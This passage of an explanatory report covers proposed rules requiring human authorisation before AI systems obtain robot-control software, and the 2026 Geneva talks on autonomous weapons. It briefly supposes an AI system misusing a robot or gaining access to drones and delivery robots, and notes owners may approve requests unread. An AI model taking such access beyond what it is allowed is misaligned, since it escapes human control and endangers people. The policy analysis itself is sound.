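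The proposal most relevant to AI systems would stop AGI from creating or downloading robot-control software unless a person authorises and supervises it. Project Fetch worked roughly this way, because a researcher approved Claude's commands. The rule would be easy to follow in a laboratory, but at home it would depend on owners, who may start approving requests without reading them. It would also not stop an owner who wanted the AI system to misuse the robot.

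### The Geneva decision

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft the rules in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether to make them binding.

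Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively.

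The scope of a binding treaty is also undecided. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes that it ban autonomous weapons that target people (ICRC, 2026). UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Russia's V2U would probably fit that description if it does choose its own targets. Most drones with terminal guidance would not, because a person chooses the target.

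If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Reuters reports that some observers already favour this, and governments did it for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could have strong rules, but Russia and the US stayed out of both of those treaties and would probably stay out again.

Even a binding treaty would apply directly only to governments, not to a person with a home-built drone or an AI system with access to one. It could still help indirectly, because if armies never build large stocks of weapons that need no operator, nobody can steal, smuggle or hack them. The treaty would not cover unarmed drones and delivery robots, which an AI system could get access to more easily than an army's weapons.
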